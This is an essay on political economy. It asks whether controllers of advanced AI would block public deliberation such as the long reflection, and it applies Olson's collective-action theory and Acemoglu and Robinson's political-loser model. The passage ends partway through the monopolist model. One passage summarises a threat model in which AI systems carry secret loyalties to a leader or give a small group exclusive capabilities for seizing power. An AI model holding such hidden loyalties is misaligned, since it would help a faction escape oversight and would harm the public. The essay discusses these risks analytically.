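# Would the controllers of advanced AI block deliberation that could cost them power? The evidence from incumbent elites

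## What is being predicted, and about whom?

Advanced AI could force decisions that nobody yet knows how to make well, such as who should own the resources of space or what rights digital minds should have. One family of proposals would postpone these decisions. Humanity would first make itself safe, then discuss its values in public for a long time, and only then take irreversible steps. An objection from political economy is that somebody will control the most capable AI systems before the discussion begins, and will have a reason to prevent it because it could end with a decision to take that control away.

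The prediction is about how people with power behave, which economists have studied for decades in settings unrelated to AI. How far their findings apply to AI depends on what kind of deliberation the proposers have in mind, who could block it, and what those people would lose.

### The plan to decide later

The best-known proposal is the *long reflection*, which the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reprints long passages from two 2018 interviews in which MacAskill described it. Humanity would first reduce its risk of extinction to basically zero. By then it would also have far more technology and intelligence than it has today. Before settling the stars or committing to one kind of civilisation, perhaps ten billion people would spend ten thousand years debating what is of value.

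MacAskill's reason is that people have often been confident and wrong about morality. Aristotle worked hard at ethics and still defended slavery, and people today probably hold some views that their descendants will find just as bad. If so, it is very valuable to keep options open until people know more. Humanity might last for billions of years, so MacAskill compared spending ten thousand years on reflection to a person spending a few minutes thinking before choosing a career. There is no agreed length, however. The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* lists suggestions from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the million years that MacAskill floated in one of the interviews.

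In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord makes the reflection the second of three phases. The first is reaching "existential security", which he describes as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low" (quoted in *What is existential security*). In the third, humanity sets about achieving its potential. On the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* podcast, Ord said that the reason to look so far ahead is to see what can wait, and that nobody has to find out now what goodness fundamentally is, so long as the world avoids the outcomes that are plainly among the worst.

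Viatopia is a more general idea than the long reflection. MacAskill uses the word for an intermediate state of society from which a nearly best future is likely to follow, whatever that future turns out to be. His essay *Viatopia* (2026) was written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The long reflection is one candidate for this state, and there may be others. The newer term mostly adds a list of features, which MacAskill calls provisional. They include material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, a wide range of futures still open, collective deliberation in which better arguments win out over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. A society could presumably have all of these without pausing for ten thousand years.

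Somebody in power has to allow the deliberation. One determined actor could pre-empt it by settling another star system or handing all decisions to an AI, so somebody must be able to prevent this for as long as the deliberation lasts. The deliberation would also rely on AI systems. MacAskill wants them to do moral philosophy and present arguments to people, who would keep the final judgement, at least for a very long time. He called it reckless to tell obedient AIs to work out what is right and then do it. Whoever commands the systems decides which of those two instructions they receive. Once people have reached a conclusion, somebody in power has to carry it out, or at least not block it.

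### Who could refuse

*Controllers of advanced AI* are the people, firms or governments who can both direct what the most capable AI systems do and exclude others from directing them. A hospital that rents a model is not a controller, because it can direct the model, within limits, but cannot stop another hospital from renting the same one. A regulator that can ban a model but cannot put it to work is not a controller either.

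In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill explains how so much could come to depend on the people who control advanced AI. Whoever builds a superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in every domain) has to align it with something, such as a chain of command or a written constitution. Under the most obvious arrangement, the project's governing board has the final say on unclear parts of the constitution and on amendments. If superintelligent labour then grows to more than 99 per cent of the economy, authority over the AI becomes close to authority over the world. The project might give power back, for example by publishing the model or passing it to political leaders, but the project would decide whether to do so.

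MacAskill makes all this conditional on a rapid and sustained "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. If progress were slower, or if several rivals were about equally advanced, each controller would have much less power, and perhaps none could block discussion for everyone.

The possible controllers of advanced AI differ in how they hold power and what they could lose. A firm's leaders hold their position through property and contract, and they answer to shareholders, courts and a government. They could lose profits or the right to run the company. A government holds its position through law and force, whether it builds the systems itself or takes charge of a firm that does, and it could lose office. Elected governments, unlike autocratic ones, expect to face that risk every few years. A project run jointly by several states belongs in the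 same category as governments, though its partners also watch one another.

A small group inside a firm or a government is a different case. MacAskill draws on *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which describes how such a group might gain power. The AI systems might be loyal to an individual leader instead of the institution, or might have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. The group might also have sole access to AI capabilities in strategy, cyberwarfare or weapons development. People who held power in this way would have no legal right to it, so an open discussion of who should be in charge would look more dangerous to them than to a board of directors.

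### Advisory and binding deliberation

*Advisory deliberation* is an organised public discussion whose conclusions the power-holder is free to ignore. Suppose an AI firm invites a thousand randomly chosen citizens to spend a year discussing which values its systems should follow. The citizens write a report, and the board reads it and does as it thinks best.

*Binding deliberation* is an organised public discussion whose conclusions take effect even if the power-holder objects. Suppose that several countries run an AI project together under a treaty that expires after twenty years, and that a convention of delegates writes the next treaty by majority vote. The country that leads the project could argue its case at the convention and still lose the vote. MacAskill recommends expiry dates for major new laws and institutions, with twenty years as his example, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view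 that every constitution and every law naturally lapses after nineteen. The example here adds the majority vote, which is what would bind the leading country.

A rule on paper binds a controller only if somebody else can enforce it, and a controller with a large enough lead might disregard the convention. How far deliberation binds a controller therefore depends on how much power others still hold. Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024) raises a version of this problem, which is how a leading country could show others that it will keep a promise to share power if it develops superintelligence first. Aldred found work on related issues but none on that one.

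The proposals do not fit neatly under either heading. In the 2018 interviews MacAskill described the long reflection as a research project, which sounds advisory, but he also hoped that people with different values would all support its result as the purpose of civilisation. The viatopian condition that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements would have to apply to the controllers too. Some versions would require the strongest party to give something up before the discussion had reached any conclusion. In a passage from *What We Owe the Future* quoted in Larks's *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022), MacAskill wants to stop any one culture from becoming powerful enough to conquer the rest, possibly through international limits on the size of a country's population.

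### Economic and political losers

A change makes someone an *economic loser* if it lowers their income, and a *political loser* if it weakens their hold on power. The same person is often both, but not always. A translator whose clients switch to AI is only an economic loser, because they had no power to lose. A minister who would no longer govern after a reform, but would earn more in business, is only a political loser.

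Controllers of advanced AI could suffer an economic loss without a political one, or the reverse. Suppose a deliberation ends with a heavy tax on AI profits but leaves the chain of command alone. The firm's owners are then economic losers, while its executives keep their authority. Suppose instead that an elected assembly takes over the right to instruct the systems, and the owners receive full market price for their shares. The executives are then political losers, though nobody is poorer. It matters which loss a controller fears, because money can compensate for lost income, but it is much less clear that it can compensate for lost power.

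### The objection, step by step

Critics have attacked the long reflection on other grounds. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson argued that only something like a world government could prevent all practically irreversible change for centuries, and that people might grow so used to a static world that they never ended it (passages excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*). In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker argued that humanity could not remove the great risks without first making many of the choices it had meant to reflect on. He also argued that anyone who saw a large enough prize in exploring the galaxy first would have a selfish reason to break off the reflection.

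Hanson and Stocker doubt that the long reflection would be good, or workable, even with well-disposed rulers. The objection from political economy is about the rulers' own interests. Stocker's point about racing comes nearest to it, but his defectors act for the sake of what they could gain, whereas the controllers in this argument act to keep what they have. It runs as follows:

1. Control of advanced AI confers great power.
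2. Public deliberation about values could redistribute that power.
3. Incumbents block what threatens their power.
4. So the controllers of advanced AI will not hold the deliberation, or let anyone else hold it.

The claim that control of AI confers great power is about technology, and its support comes from arguments like MacAskill's about the intelligence explosion. Binding deliberation could redistribute that power almost by definition, but advisory deliberation has no legal force, so the claim needs a further explanation of how it could weaken a controller's hold on power.

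The steps of the argument also don't fully support its conclusion. Incumbents who try to block a change sometimes fail. They may also misjudge what threatens them, and so ignore a real threat or resist a harmless change. And a controller has milder options than refusal, such as making the discussion advisory instead of binding, or leaving the question of who controls the AI off the agenda. Controllers could therefore have the motives the objection describes, and some deliberation could still take place.

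MacAskill accepts part of the reasoning about incumbents. In the 2025 essay he says that researchers have known for decades of voting methods far better than the usual ones, but major institutions have hardly adopted any of them because a new way of making decisions changes the balance of power. He also draws hope from incumbents' caution, since political leaders who are now on top would not want to gamble on a new world order and so may well agree to slow down a very rapid intelligence explosion. But a leader who is cautious in this way might accept the slowdown and still refuse the discussion it was meant to allow.

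The two economic theories bear on the claim that incumbents block what threatens their power, but they concern different losses. Mancur Olson argued that organised groups obstruct changes that would cut their members' share of income, so his theory is mainly about economic losers. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory is about political losers. They argued that rulers may block even a change that would make their whole society richer if they fear losing their position. On the face of it, Olson's theory fits the owners of an AI firm defending their profits, and Acemoglu and Robinson's fits a government that fears for its rule.

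## How do organised groups block change on Olson's account, and has it held up?

Olson's theory starts from the observation that most groups of people with a shared interest never act on it. He uses this to explain why the few groups that do act can hold up changes that would benefit nearly everyone else. Olson, an economist, worked out the logic in 1965 and applied it to the growth of countries in 1982. Many studies have since tested his claims about growth, and they have fairly often found that long-stable countries grow more slowly, but much less often that interest groups are the reason.

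### Why some groups organise and others do not

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily band together to pursue it, even if they are all rational and self-interested and agree about what they want. Many social scientists in the early 1960s had assumed that they would. Olson's entry *collective action* in a dictionary of economics (Olson, 2008) gives the example of farmers who grow the same crop and would all gain from a tariff on imports. If the tariff passes, every farmer gets the higher price, including those who paid nothing to the farm lobby. One farmer's dues are very unlikely to decide whether it passes. Each farmer therefore does better to keep the money and hope that the others pay, which economists call free-riding. If they all do this, there is no lobby.

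Suppose a campaign costs C and is worth V to the whole group, and one member receives a fraction f of the benefit. That member gains from funding the whole campaign alone only if f × V is greater than C, or equivalently if V/C is greater than 1/f. *Political Institutions, Public Policy and Economic Growth* (Lane and Ersson, 1986) treats this as the minimum condition for acting in Olson's model. In an industry with two equal firms, f is one half, so either firm gains from lobbying alone if the joint gain is more than twice the cost. With ten equal firms, the gain must be more than ten times the cost, and with a million equal farmers, more than a million times.

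Small groups also have the advantage that their members can bargain. If there are only two firms, each notices what the other does and can offer to contribute if the other does too. In a group of a million, nobody notices whether one person has contributed, so members can't bargain this way. Even small groups tend to do less than would be best for them, because each member stops contributing when their own share of the added benefit no longer covers the cost. The largest member usually contributes more than its share. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small, and one of his examples was NATO, whose larger members carried a disproportionate part of the burden.

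Olson's argument about group size is stronger where members have to divide the benefit, as with a subsidy of fixed size or a share of a market. Some goods, often including a change in the law, cost the same however many people enjoy them. Adding people to the group then takes nothing from existing members and makes it more likely that someone in it is rich or keen enough to pay for the whole thing, so a large group may need fewer contributors than a small one.

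Large groups do sometimes organise, and Olson explains this by *selective incentives*, which are rewards or punishments that depend on whether a person has contributed their share. A union can make membership a condition of getting the job. Farm organisations in the United States have deducted their dues from the rebates that cooperatives and insurance companies give farmers. Associations of doctors and lawyers offer journals, referrals and insurance, and some can stop a non-member from practising. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed have no such incentives. Olson observed that in no major country do most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for consumers, although they all pay the prices that organised producers have obtained.

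Selective incentives are also easier to find for people who are already established. Doctors usually organise before manual workers, and skilled workers before unskilled ones. People who would profit from entering a closed trade almost never have selective incentives, since they are not yet in it. Olson concluded that collective action tends to favour the establishment. So when a change would hurt a few insiders and help many outsiders, the insiders are likely to be the only ones who argue their case. The controllers of advanced AI would be few and already organised, while the public that might want a say over AI would be about as large and scattered as a group can be.

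### How coalitions slow a society down

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson asked what happens to a country as such groups form one after another. He focused mainly on what he called *distributional coalitions*, organised groups that seek a larger share of society's income for their members instead of adding to the total. Examples include a lobby for a tax loophole and a group of firms that fixes prices.

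Forming a coalition takes able leadership and some luck. In *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed*, an essay in *Resources* based on the book, Olson's favourite example is the young Jimmy Hoffa, who organised a warehouse on a hot day when a shipment of ripe strawberries had to go out at once. Once formed, a coalition seldom disbands, because its officers would lose their jobs and selective incentives keep its members from leaving. A country that avoids violent upheaval therefore accumulates these groups. This is the second of nine implications Olson drew from his theory, and the others about blocking depend on it.

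Coalitions make decisions more slowly than the people and firms that belong to them. An owner can change a firm's policy in an afternoon, but a coalition has to get its members to agree and then often has to negotiate with a government or an employer. *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Olson's phrase for the result, "crowded agendas and bargaining tables". New technology makes the delays worse because it upsets existing bargains. If a union and a factory have agreed how many people work each machine, they have to negotiate again before a new machine can replace the old one. A coalition can therefore hold up a change without intending to, even when most of its members would accept it.

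Olson also expected successful coalitions to be exclusive. Once a coalition is big enough to succeed, new members would take a share of the gains without adding much to its strength. A trade that keeps out newcomers directly blocks change, since new methods often arrive with new people.

Slow decisions alone are weak evidence that anyone is blocking change. The same blog post quotes the journalist Ezra Klein on the approval of "parklets", small public seating areas built in parking spaces. Klein described well-meaning people whose separate, sensible worries about fire safety, disabled access and lost revenue led to an outcome that everyone rather disliked. He attributed this mostly to fear of blame. An outside observer would struggle to tell this from a case where an organised group was defending its income.

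Olson thought that war, revolution or occupation could destroy the coalitions, but in the *Resources* essay he also listed peaceful remedies. Encouraging coalitions to cover more of society might help a little, because their own members would then bear more of the damage the coalitions cause. If people came to accept his diagnosis, national leaders could repeal the laws that favour special interests and enforce antitrust law against every price-fixing group, but he did not expect this until the left or the right took the problem seriously. He thought it more promising to widen the area within which people trade freely and governments set policy. The guilds of early modern Europe, for example, controlled manufacturing in their own towns. When customers became free to buy goods from elsewhere, industry grew up in the countryside and in new towns where no guild had authority. The guilds could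 not get the new national governments to suppress it, because lobbying on that scale needed larger organisations than they could build quickly. On this account, a blocking group can keep its members and money and still lose if the decision moves to a place where it is not organised.

### The arithmetic of narrow and encompassing groups

How much damage a coalition will tolerate depends on how much of it falls on its own members. Let F be the share of national income that the members earn. If the group wins an amount T from the rest of society, and national income shrinks by L as a result, the members bear about F × L of that loss. They come out ahead as long as

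T > F × L, or equivalently L/T < 1/F.

A lobby whose members earn 1 per cent of national income bears about 1 per cent of a subsidy's cost to society, so it gains from a $1 million subsidy until that cost reaches $100 million. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, put the typical American lobby's share of income below 1 per cent, so for most lobbies the limit would be more than 100 times the subsidy.

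| Share of national income (F) | Loss to society at which the group stops, per $1 it wins |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $100 |
| One third | $3 |
| One half | $2 |
| Four fifths | $1.25 |

The same number applies to projects that would make the country richer. If the group spends C on something that raises national income by G, its members receive F × G, so the project pays only if G/C is greater than 1/F. The free-riding farmer faced the same condition within his group. A lobby whose members receive 1 per cent of national income will therefore fund a project only if it raises national income by more than a hundred times what the lobby spends, yet it will support redistribution that costs the country up to a hundred times what its members gain.

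These ratios are limits on the harm that a group would accept, and are a poor guide to how much harm it does. A lobby has no wish to cost society $100 million if it can get its $1 million with less damage, though a narrow group also has little reason to look for a less damaging way. The calculation also assumes that losses fall on everyone in proportion to income, so a group that could make others bear the whole loss would have no limit on the harm it would accept.

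An *encompassing organisation* is one with a large F. A Swedish critic, Agne Gustafsson, took Olson to be counting members, but Olson (1986) replied in *An Appreciation of the Tests and Criticisms* that what counts is the proportion of a country's income-earning capacity. A handful of people can be encompassing if they earn enough, and a million subsistence farmers may not be. His main example was Sweden, where one large labour organisation covered practically all unionised manual workers and the employers' organisations were similarly broad. He did not think such groups were public-spirited. In the *Resources* essay he expected them to keep fighting mainly over shares, but in less wasteful ways.

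### The stationary bandit

Olson later applied the same reasoning to rulers. The 1993 article describes Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but suppressed the bandits in it. Most of the people there apparently preferred him to the bandits. Both were thieves, but a roving bandit takes everything he can carry and moves on. A *stationary bandit* expects to collect from the same people next year, so he gains more by taking only part of what they produce, so that they keep producing. He also gains from keeping other thieves away and from paying for anything else that raises taxable income enough for the extra tax to cover the expense.

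How far the ruler goes depends on his share of national income. Suppose the tax rate that brings in the most revenue is one third. He then receives a third of any increase in national income, so he will spend on public goods until the last dollar he spends raises national income by only three dollars. At that tax rate, collecting one more dollar in tax reduces national income by three dollars, which lowers his revenue by one dollar, so he breaks even.

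A ruling majority would stop raising taxes sooner. If it also earns a third of national income in the market, collecting that same extra dollar costs it two dollars, one in lost tax and one in lost earnings, so it does better with a lower rate. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996), McGuire and Olson proved that such a majority always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would. If it earns a large enough share of market income, it becomes what they called a "super-encompassing" interest, which redistributes nothing to itself and provides the ideal level of public goods.

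In *Power and Prosperity*, a hostile review of Olson's last book, the political scientist Woodruff (2001) pointed out that this argument depends only on a group's share of income, not on whether it is a majority. In a very unequal country, a small clique could therefore be super-encompassing, and in principle one person could. Woodruff meant this as a refutation of Olson's case for democracy, and it seems right, at least for the part that rests on market income. A person who earned nearly all of a country's income would have little reason to take the rest, but we can't infer from this whether that person would let anyone else decide how the country is run.

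The 1/F rule cannot settle that question because it assumes that F, a person's share of national income, stays the same whatever happens. Suppose a reform would double national income but remove from office a ruler who collects a third of it. He would welcome the reform if he were sure of keeping his third. If his share fell to a thirtieth, national income would have to rise tenfold for him to break even, and if he were left with nothing, no rise would be enough. An encompassing interest discourages waste while the ruler stays in power, but it gives him no reason to step down, and the more he collects, the more he would be giving up. Acemoglu and Robinson built their theory around that kind of loss.

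Olson called autocracy "a most profitable occupation" and thought that whoever overthrew an autocrat would normally take the job. He traced democracy to situations in which no single party could take and keep control. After the English civil wars, no faction was strong enough to defeat all the others, and in 1689 the leaders settled for a parliament that included all of them, with an independent judiciary and a Bill of Rights to protect them from one another. A balance of force was not enough, because each leader might have set himself up as a small autocrat in his own region. The factions also had to be too mixed together, or the regions too weak to survive alone, for the leaders to divide the country in this way.

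The stationary bandit's restraint also depends on how long he expects to stay. A ruler who cares only about surviving the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, which makes him a roving bandit again. His subjects know this, and although he can promise to respect their property, an autocrat by definition has no independent court above him to hold him to it. Olson inferred that autocracies rarely perform well economically for more than a generation.

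Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions Olson's account of what motivates rulers. Much of his argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximising firm, which does not seem to fit Stalin or Mao well. Olson partly conceded this when he wrote that the social costs of autocrats come mostly from their appetite for military power, prestige and larger domains. A ruler who wants those things for their own sake may accept losses that a revenue-maximising ruler would not.

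### Do stable countries grow more slowly?

Researchers have mostly tested the 1982 book, particularly its claim that coalitions build up in stable countries and slow their growth. Olson's main evidence was a comparison of countries after the Second World War. Dictatorship and Allied occupation had destroyed the interest groups of Germany and Japan, which then grew rapidly. Britain had gone the longest without upheaval or invasion, and had the slowest growth of the developed democracies. He added South Korea and Taiwan, where Japanese colonial rule had prevented independent organisations from forming.

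The war destroyed factories as well as lobbies, and a country that has lost much of its capital grows quickly while it rebuilds, whatever has happened to its interest groups. Several economists have preferred this catching-up explanation to Olson's. Woodruff dismissed Olson's account of Germany and Japan as "flatly absurd" without saying why, but he gave reasons for rejecting Olson's account of China. Olson held that the Cultural Revolution had broken up the interest groups of the planned economy and so cleared the way for reform. Because Olson blamed such groups for inflation and overinvestment, his account implies that both should have been milder in China afterwards than in Brezhnev's Soviet Union, but according to Woodruff they were worse.

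Britain became a problem for Olson's theory almost as soon as his book came out. In *The rise and decline of Mancur Olson's view*, the economist Rosser observes that Margaret Thatcher's governments broke the power of special interests without an invasion or a revolution, and that a stagnant economy recovered. Rosser takes this to undercut the idea that a stable democracy must stagnate. Olson had accepted that a peaceful cure was possible, but only once people generally accepted his diagnosis. The British case shows that entrenched groups sometimes lose to an elected government through ordinary politics.

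Peter Murrell's test avoids some of these difficulties. He compared old and new industries in Britain and West Germany, according to *How Rich Countries Die* (Greenspun 2009), a blog post that summarises Olson's book. New industries have not had time to acquire many coalitions, so if coalitions held Britain back, its old industries should have lagged further behind its new ones than Germany's did. Murrell found that the gap was significantly larger in Britain. Anything that affects all British industry alike, such as national character or the general level of taxes, cannot explain a gap between Britain's old and new industries. War damage might still explain some of the difference between the countries, if rebuilding gave Germany's old industries modern equipment.

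Other researchers compared many countries statistically. Kwang Choi built an index of how long each country had kept its political structure intact, and Lane and Ersson extended it to 24 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, for 1961 to 1983. Their first check went against Olson. If slow-changing institutions drive growth, growth should differ more between countries than from year to year within a country, and it did not. Countries' average growth rates were not very stable either, with a correlation of only 0.52 between the 1960s and 1971 to 1983.

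The long-run averages supported the theory better. Countries that were poorer in 1957 grew faster, as the catching-up explanation implies, but this accounted for less than half of the differences in growth. When Lane and Ersson added Choi's index, the fit improved, and the index mattered more than starting income. Allowing for the size of the service sector did not change this. Long stability therefore went with slow growth even among countries with similar starting incomes. This answers part of the objection about catching up, though 24 countries is a small sample.

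Lane and Ersson found little evidence that the groups themselves affected growth. They measured trade unions because these were the coalitions with the best data. Countries with more union members grew slightly more slowly, and those with more centralised unions grew slightly faster. Olson expected both results, but neither relationship was strong. West Germany also looks less like a miracle over this period, because its average growth put it in the slowest of their four bands, with Britain and the United States, while Japan was still in the fastest.

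In the book, Olson compared the American states, which share a currency and a national government. He counted a state's age from when it joined the Union, or from the end of the Civil War for the defeated Confederate states, whose institutions the Union had largely rebuilt. Older states had more labour union members and slower growth, and states with more union members grew more slowly.

Olson had tested his proposition on data from the 1960s. Oates and Wallis, in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?* (1988), retested it on a panel of states that covered the twentieth century. They found no convincing evidence that older states grow more slowly when other things are equal. They also found that younger states typically had relatively large governments, although one might expect the reverse if coalitions make government grow. The results supported the theory only when they attributed all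 population movement to Olson's forces. But people who leave Ohio for Arizona may be escaping an economy that coalitions have slowed down, or they may be moving for the weather. Only the first kind of move belongs in the estimate, and Oates and Wallis saw no good way to tell the two apart.

Two reviews in 2007, twenty-five years after Olson's book, reached different verdicts on largely the same literature. Heckelman, in *Explaining the rain*, judged that the theory had on the whole been well received, with about equal support from statistical tests and from descriptive studies of single countries. Bischoff, in *Model uncertainty, political learning, and institutions*, called the evidence mixed and the support limited. Bischoff's explanation of the results shows how both verdicts are possible.

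Bischoff divides the theory into two steps, in which political stability leads to more interest groups and more interest groups lead to slower growth. Most studies compare stability with growth directly, and most of those find that stable countries grow more slowly. Fewer studies test the steps separately. Results on the first step are mixed and depend heavily on how the researcher defines stability. On the second step, most of the studies that Heckelman had collected found weak support or none. These studies are few because data on the number of groups are scarce. Counting groups may also be a poor measure, since it gives an encompassing federation the same weight as a small cartel.

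Something other than coalitions could therefore be slowing growth in stable countries. Bischoff suggests that voters and politicians do not fully understand the economy and have to learn which policies work by trying them. In his model, parties in a long-stable democracy start from inherited positions and more often fail to adjust when conditions change, so growth slows without any group defending its income. Most of the studies also compare different countries at one time, so they do not show directly that any one country slows down as it ages.

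Lane and Ersson also mention the complaint that nobody could refute the theory, because its defenders can always add an assumption to save it. Sweden shows how this might happen. It stayed out of the war and kept its lobbies, yet its economy grew well. Olson's answer, as Econlib reports it, was that Sweden's organisations were encompassing. That answer does follow from the 1/F rule, which was in the book from the start. But unless researchers can measure F before they look at the growth figures, anyone can call a successful country's organisations encompassing and an unsuccessful country's narrow. Olson's general reply to critics was that a theory is useful because it leaves things out, and that a physicist can learn from how bodies fall in a vacuum without assuming a vacuum when designing parachutes.

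### When a storm removed the blocking group

The statistical studies measure blocking only through its supposed effect on growth. For *The Politics of Institutional Reform* (2019), the Stanford political scientist Terry Moe looked for a case where he could observe a blocking group disappear, and found one in New Orleans schools after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. According to City Journal's review, reformers of American public education had for years won only small victories because teachers' unions, school districts and their political allies blocked or weakened their other proposals. School boards and superintendents also resisted, since their power and prestige depend on how the schools are run. In Olson's terms they are partly a distributional coalition, but they were protecting their positions as well as their incomes.

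The storm destroyed the school buildings and scattered the people who had defended the old system. CRPE's *What New Orleans Can Teach Us About the Forces Blocking Change*, a review from an education research centre, describes these defenders as a coalition that benefited from the system's jobs, resources and privileges. The same officials who had made small repairs before the storm then replaced the whole system. According to the Hoover Institution's *The Politics of Institutional Reform* (2019), Moe concludes that many ordinary decision-makers want to fix failing institutions, but that vested interests stifle them in normal times.

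Moe calls the hidden side of that power its "second face". When officials expect a reform to fail, they do not propose it, so there is no vote or veto to record. An observer of New Orleans in 2004 would have seen cautious officials and little open conflict, and might have concluded that nobody wanted radical change. How much the defenders had been preventing became clear only after they had gone.

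This is one city, and the storm changed much more than the balance of power. The population had left, the authorities dismissed the teachers, and somebody had to rebuild the schools. Any of these might have led to a new system even if the old defenders had kept some of their strength. Still, the case fits Olson's account unusually well, and so does its aftermath. *The Politics of School Takeover and Return to Local Control*, an interview study covering 2006–07 to 2012–13, traces how new interests moved in. Act 35, the law under which the state took over most of the schools, encouraged non-profit organisations to become politically active, and the reformers who had secured it went on to make policy themselves. As the city moved almost entirely to charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, a different set of people acquired a stake in keeping the new system.

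### Growth rates and refusals

Moe's study is also the only one of these that directly examines whether a reform could happen. The others measure growth rates, numbers of interest groups, union membership and the size of government. They were designed to explain why some economies do better than others, and none of them measures whether a group would allow a public discussion. A group's effect on growth need not match its willingness to allow one. A coalition of slow-moving trade associations might hold back growth for decades but not object to a national debate about values, as long as its tariffs were safe. An AI firm might add greatly to growth by adopting every new technology at once, while keeping the question of who commands its systems off any agenda.

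## Why would rulers block a change that makes society richer?

In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers block changes that would make them easier to remove. They later built a fuller mathematical model of this idea in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). In both papers, they reject an older explanation that economic losers block progress.

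### The economic-loser view

The older explanation is that groups who would earn less under a new technology use their political influence to block it. Acemoglu and Robinson trace this idea to the economist Simon Kuznets in 1968, and credit Olson and the economic historian Joel Mokyr with developing it at length.

Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, explains why people harmed by a new technology turn to politics. In a market, they can refuse to buy a new product, but they can't stop others from buying it, even if those purchases will put them out of work. To block it, they have to seek help outside the market, from a parliament, a court, a licensing board or a mob. Almost every new technology makes somebody worse off, so somebody nearly always has a reason to seek that help.

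Mokyr describes societies as deciding on a new technology through a mixture of three procedures. The market weighs people's preferences by their spending, a referendum gives each person one vote, and sometimes a smaller body such as a parliament, a panel of experts or a dictator decides for everyone. An invention that the rich want and the poor majority dislikes would be adopted under the market but rejected in a referendum. Each side wants the procedure under which it expects to win, so much of the struggle is over which one will apply. Some resisters want a different new technology from the one the market would choose, rather than a return to old methods.

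Krusell and Rios-Rull (1992), in *Choosing Not To Grow*, built a voting model of the economic-loser view. People live for three periods and must work with a technology for two before they can manage others who use it. By middle age, a future manager has put years into skills that a newer technology would make less valuable. Managers also need young workers, whom a new technology draws away. Voters can ban new technologies by taxing them at 100 per cent. Managers and those training to manage existing technologies tend to favour the ban. The young oppose it, as do old unskilled workers, who face less competition for their jobs when some of the young train for a new technology.

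In the examples Krusell and Rios-Rull computed, the economy ends up either growing permanently or not growing at all, depending on how skills are spread at the start, especially among the middle-aged. *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (1996), the version they published later, has a long cycle instead. People who profited from the last innovation get the next one prohibited, and innovation resumes only as they leave the economy.

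The losses from this kind of blocking could be very large. Prescott and Parente (1999), in *Monopoly Rights*, modelled an economy where one coalition in each industry has the sole right to supply its services, such as labour, to all firms that use a particular production process. They found that ending these rights could well raise output roughly threefold, with no additional labour or capital.

### Why not allow the change and tax it?

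If output could triple, the rest of society could pay the coalition everything it used to earn and still have far more left than before. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore ask why a group powerful enough to block an innovation would not allow it and tax the gains.

Krusell and Rios-Rull assumed that governments could not compensate people hurt by a new technology, and said that allowing such payments might fundamentally change their model's predictions. A rival candidate could then promise both the technology and the payments, and so beat any policy that left everyone worse off. They thought the assumption crude but not unrealistic, since governments cannot fully commit to making the payments.

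Acemoglu and Robinson also say that economic losers have blocked major changes in relatively few cases. The Luddites, skilled weavers who had lost their work to machines, tried and failed. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that people who lose income but have no power cannot stop a change, and that people who have power and would keep it have no reason to. Under the *political-loser hypothesis*, the people who block change are therefore those who have power and fear that the change would weaken it.

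The argument assumes that a group strong enough to block a change is also strong enough to tax the gains from it. A government usually has both powers, but a private group may only be able to obstruct. *Rents and economic development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2019) describes the case of Carlos Slim, who seems to have been in this position. Slim acquired Mexico's landline telephone monopoly when the state privatised it in 1990, and he could resist regulation through the *amparo*, a legal device that lets a citizen claim that a particular law does not apply to him. The OECD estimated that monopoly power cost Mexico 1.8 per cent of GDP a year between 2005 and 2009, and the total was far more than Slim's wealth. But Slim was not the government, so he could not have opened the market to competitors and then taxed them.

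"Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development" (2000) accepts that limits on taxation might explain some blocking, but argues that a group with enough influence to block a change could probably also lobby for a share of the gains. This argument is more convincing for a ruling class than for a trade union that can refuse to work a new machine but has no say over the budget. The political-loser hypothesis therefore does not replace Olson's account for such unions and similar groups.

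### A monopolist who also governs

The 2000 paper puts the argument into a simple model. A monopolist makes a manufactured good and also controls the government. A rival has a better way of making the same good and would capture the whole market if it could enter. The monopolist can pay to keep the rival out, or can let it in and tax its sales. The decision depends on its old profits, the tax it could collect from the rival, and four other quantities:

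- T is the tax that the monopolist collects from ordinary citizens if it is in power. These are its *political rents*, the income that comes from holding power and ends when power is lost.
- q is its chance of keeping power if it blocks the new technology.
- s is its chance of keeping power if it allows the new technology. The model assumes that s is never higher than q.
- C is what it costs to block.

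A monopolist that blocks the new technology keeps its profits even if it loses power. If it allows the technology, it is certain to lose its market, so it has nothing if it also loses power. The possible outcomes below are for T = 10, old profits of 2 and tax revenue of 5 from the new technology, before subtracting the cost of blocking.

| | Keeps power | Loses power |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the technology | 10 + 2 = 12 | 2 |
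| Allows the technology | 10 + 5 = 15 | 0 |

Weighting each outcome by its probability, the monopolist expects q × T + old profits − C if it blocks, and s × (T + new tax revenue) if it does not. It therefore blocks if

(q − s) × T + old profits − s × new tax revenue > C.

The term (q − s) × T is the amount of political rent that it expects to lose by allowing the change.

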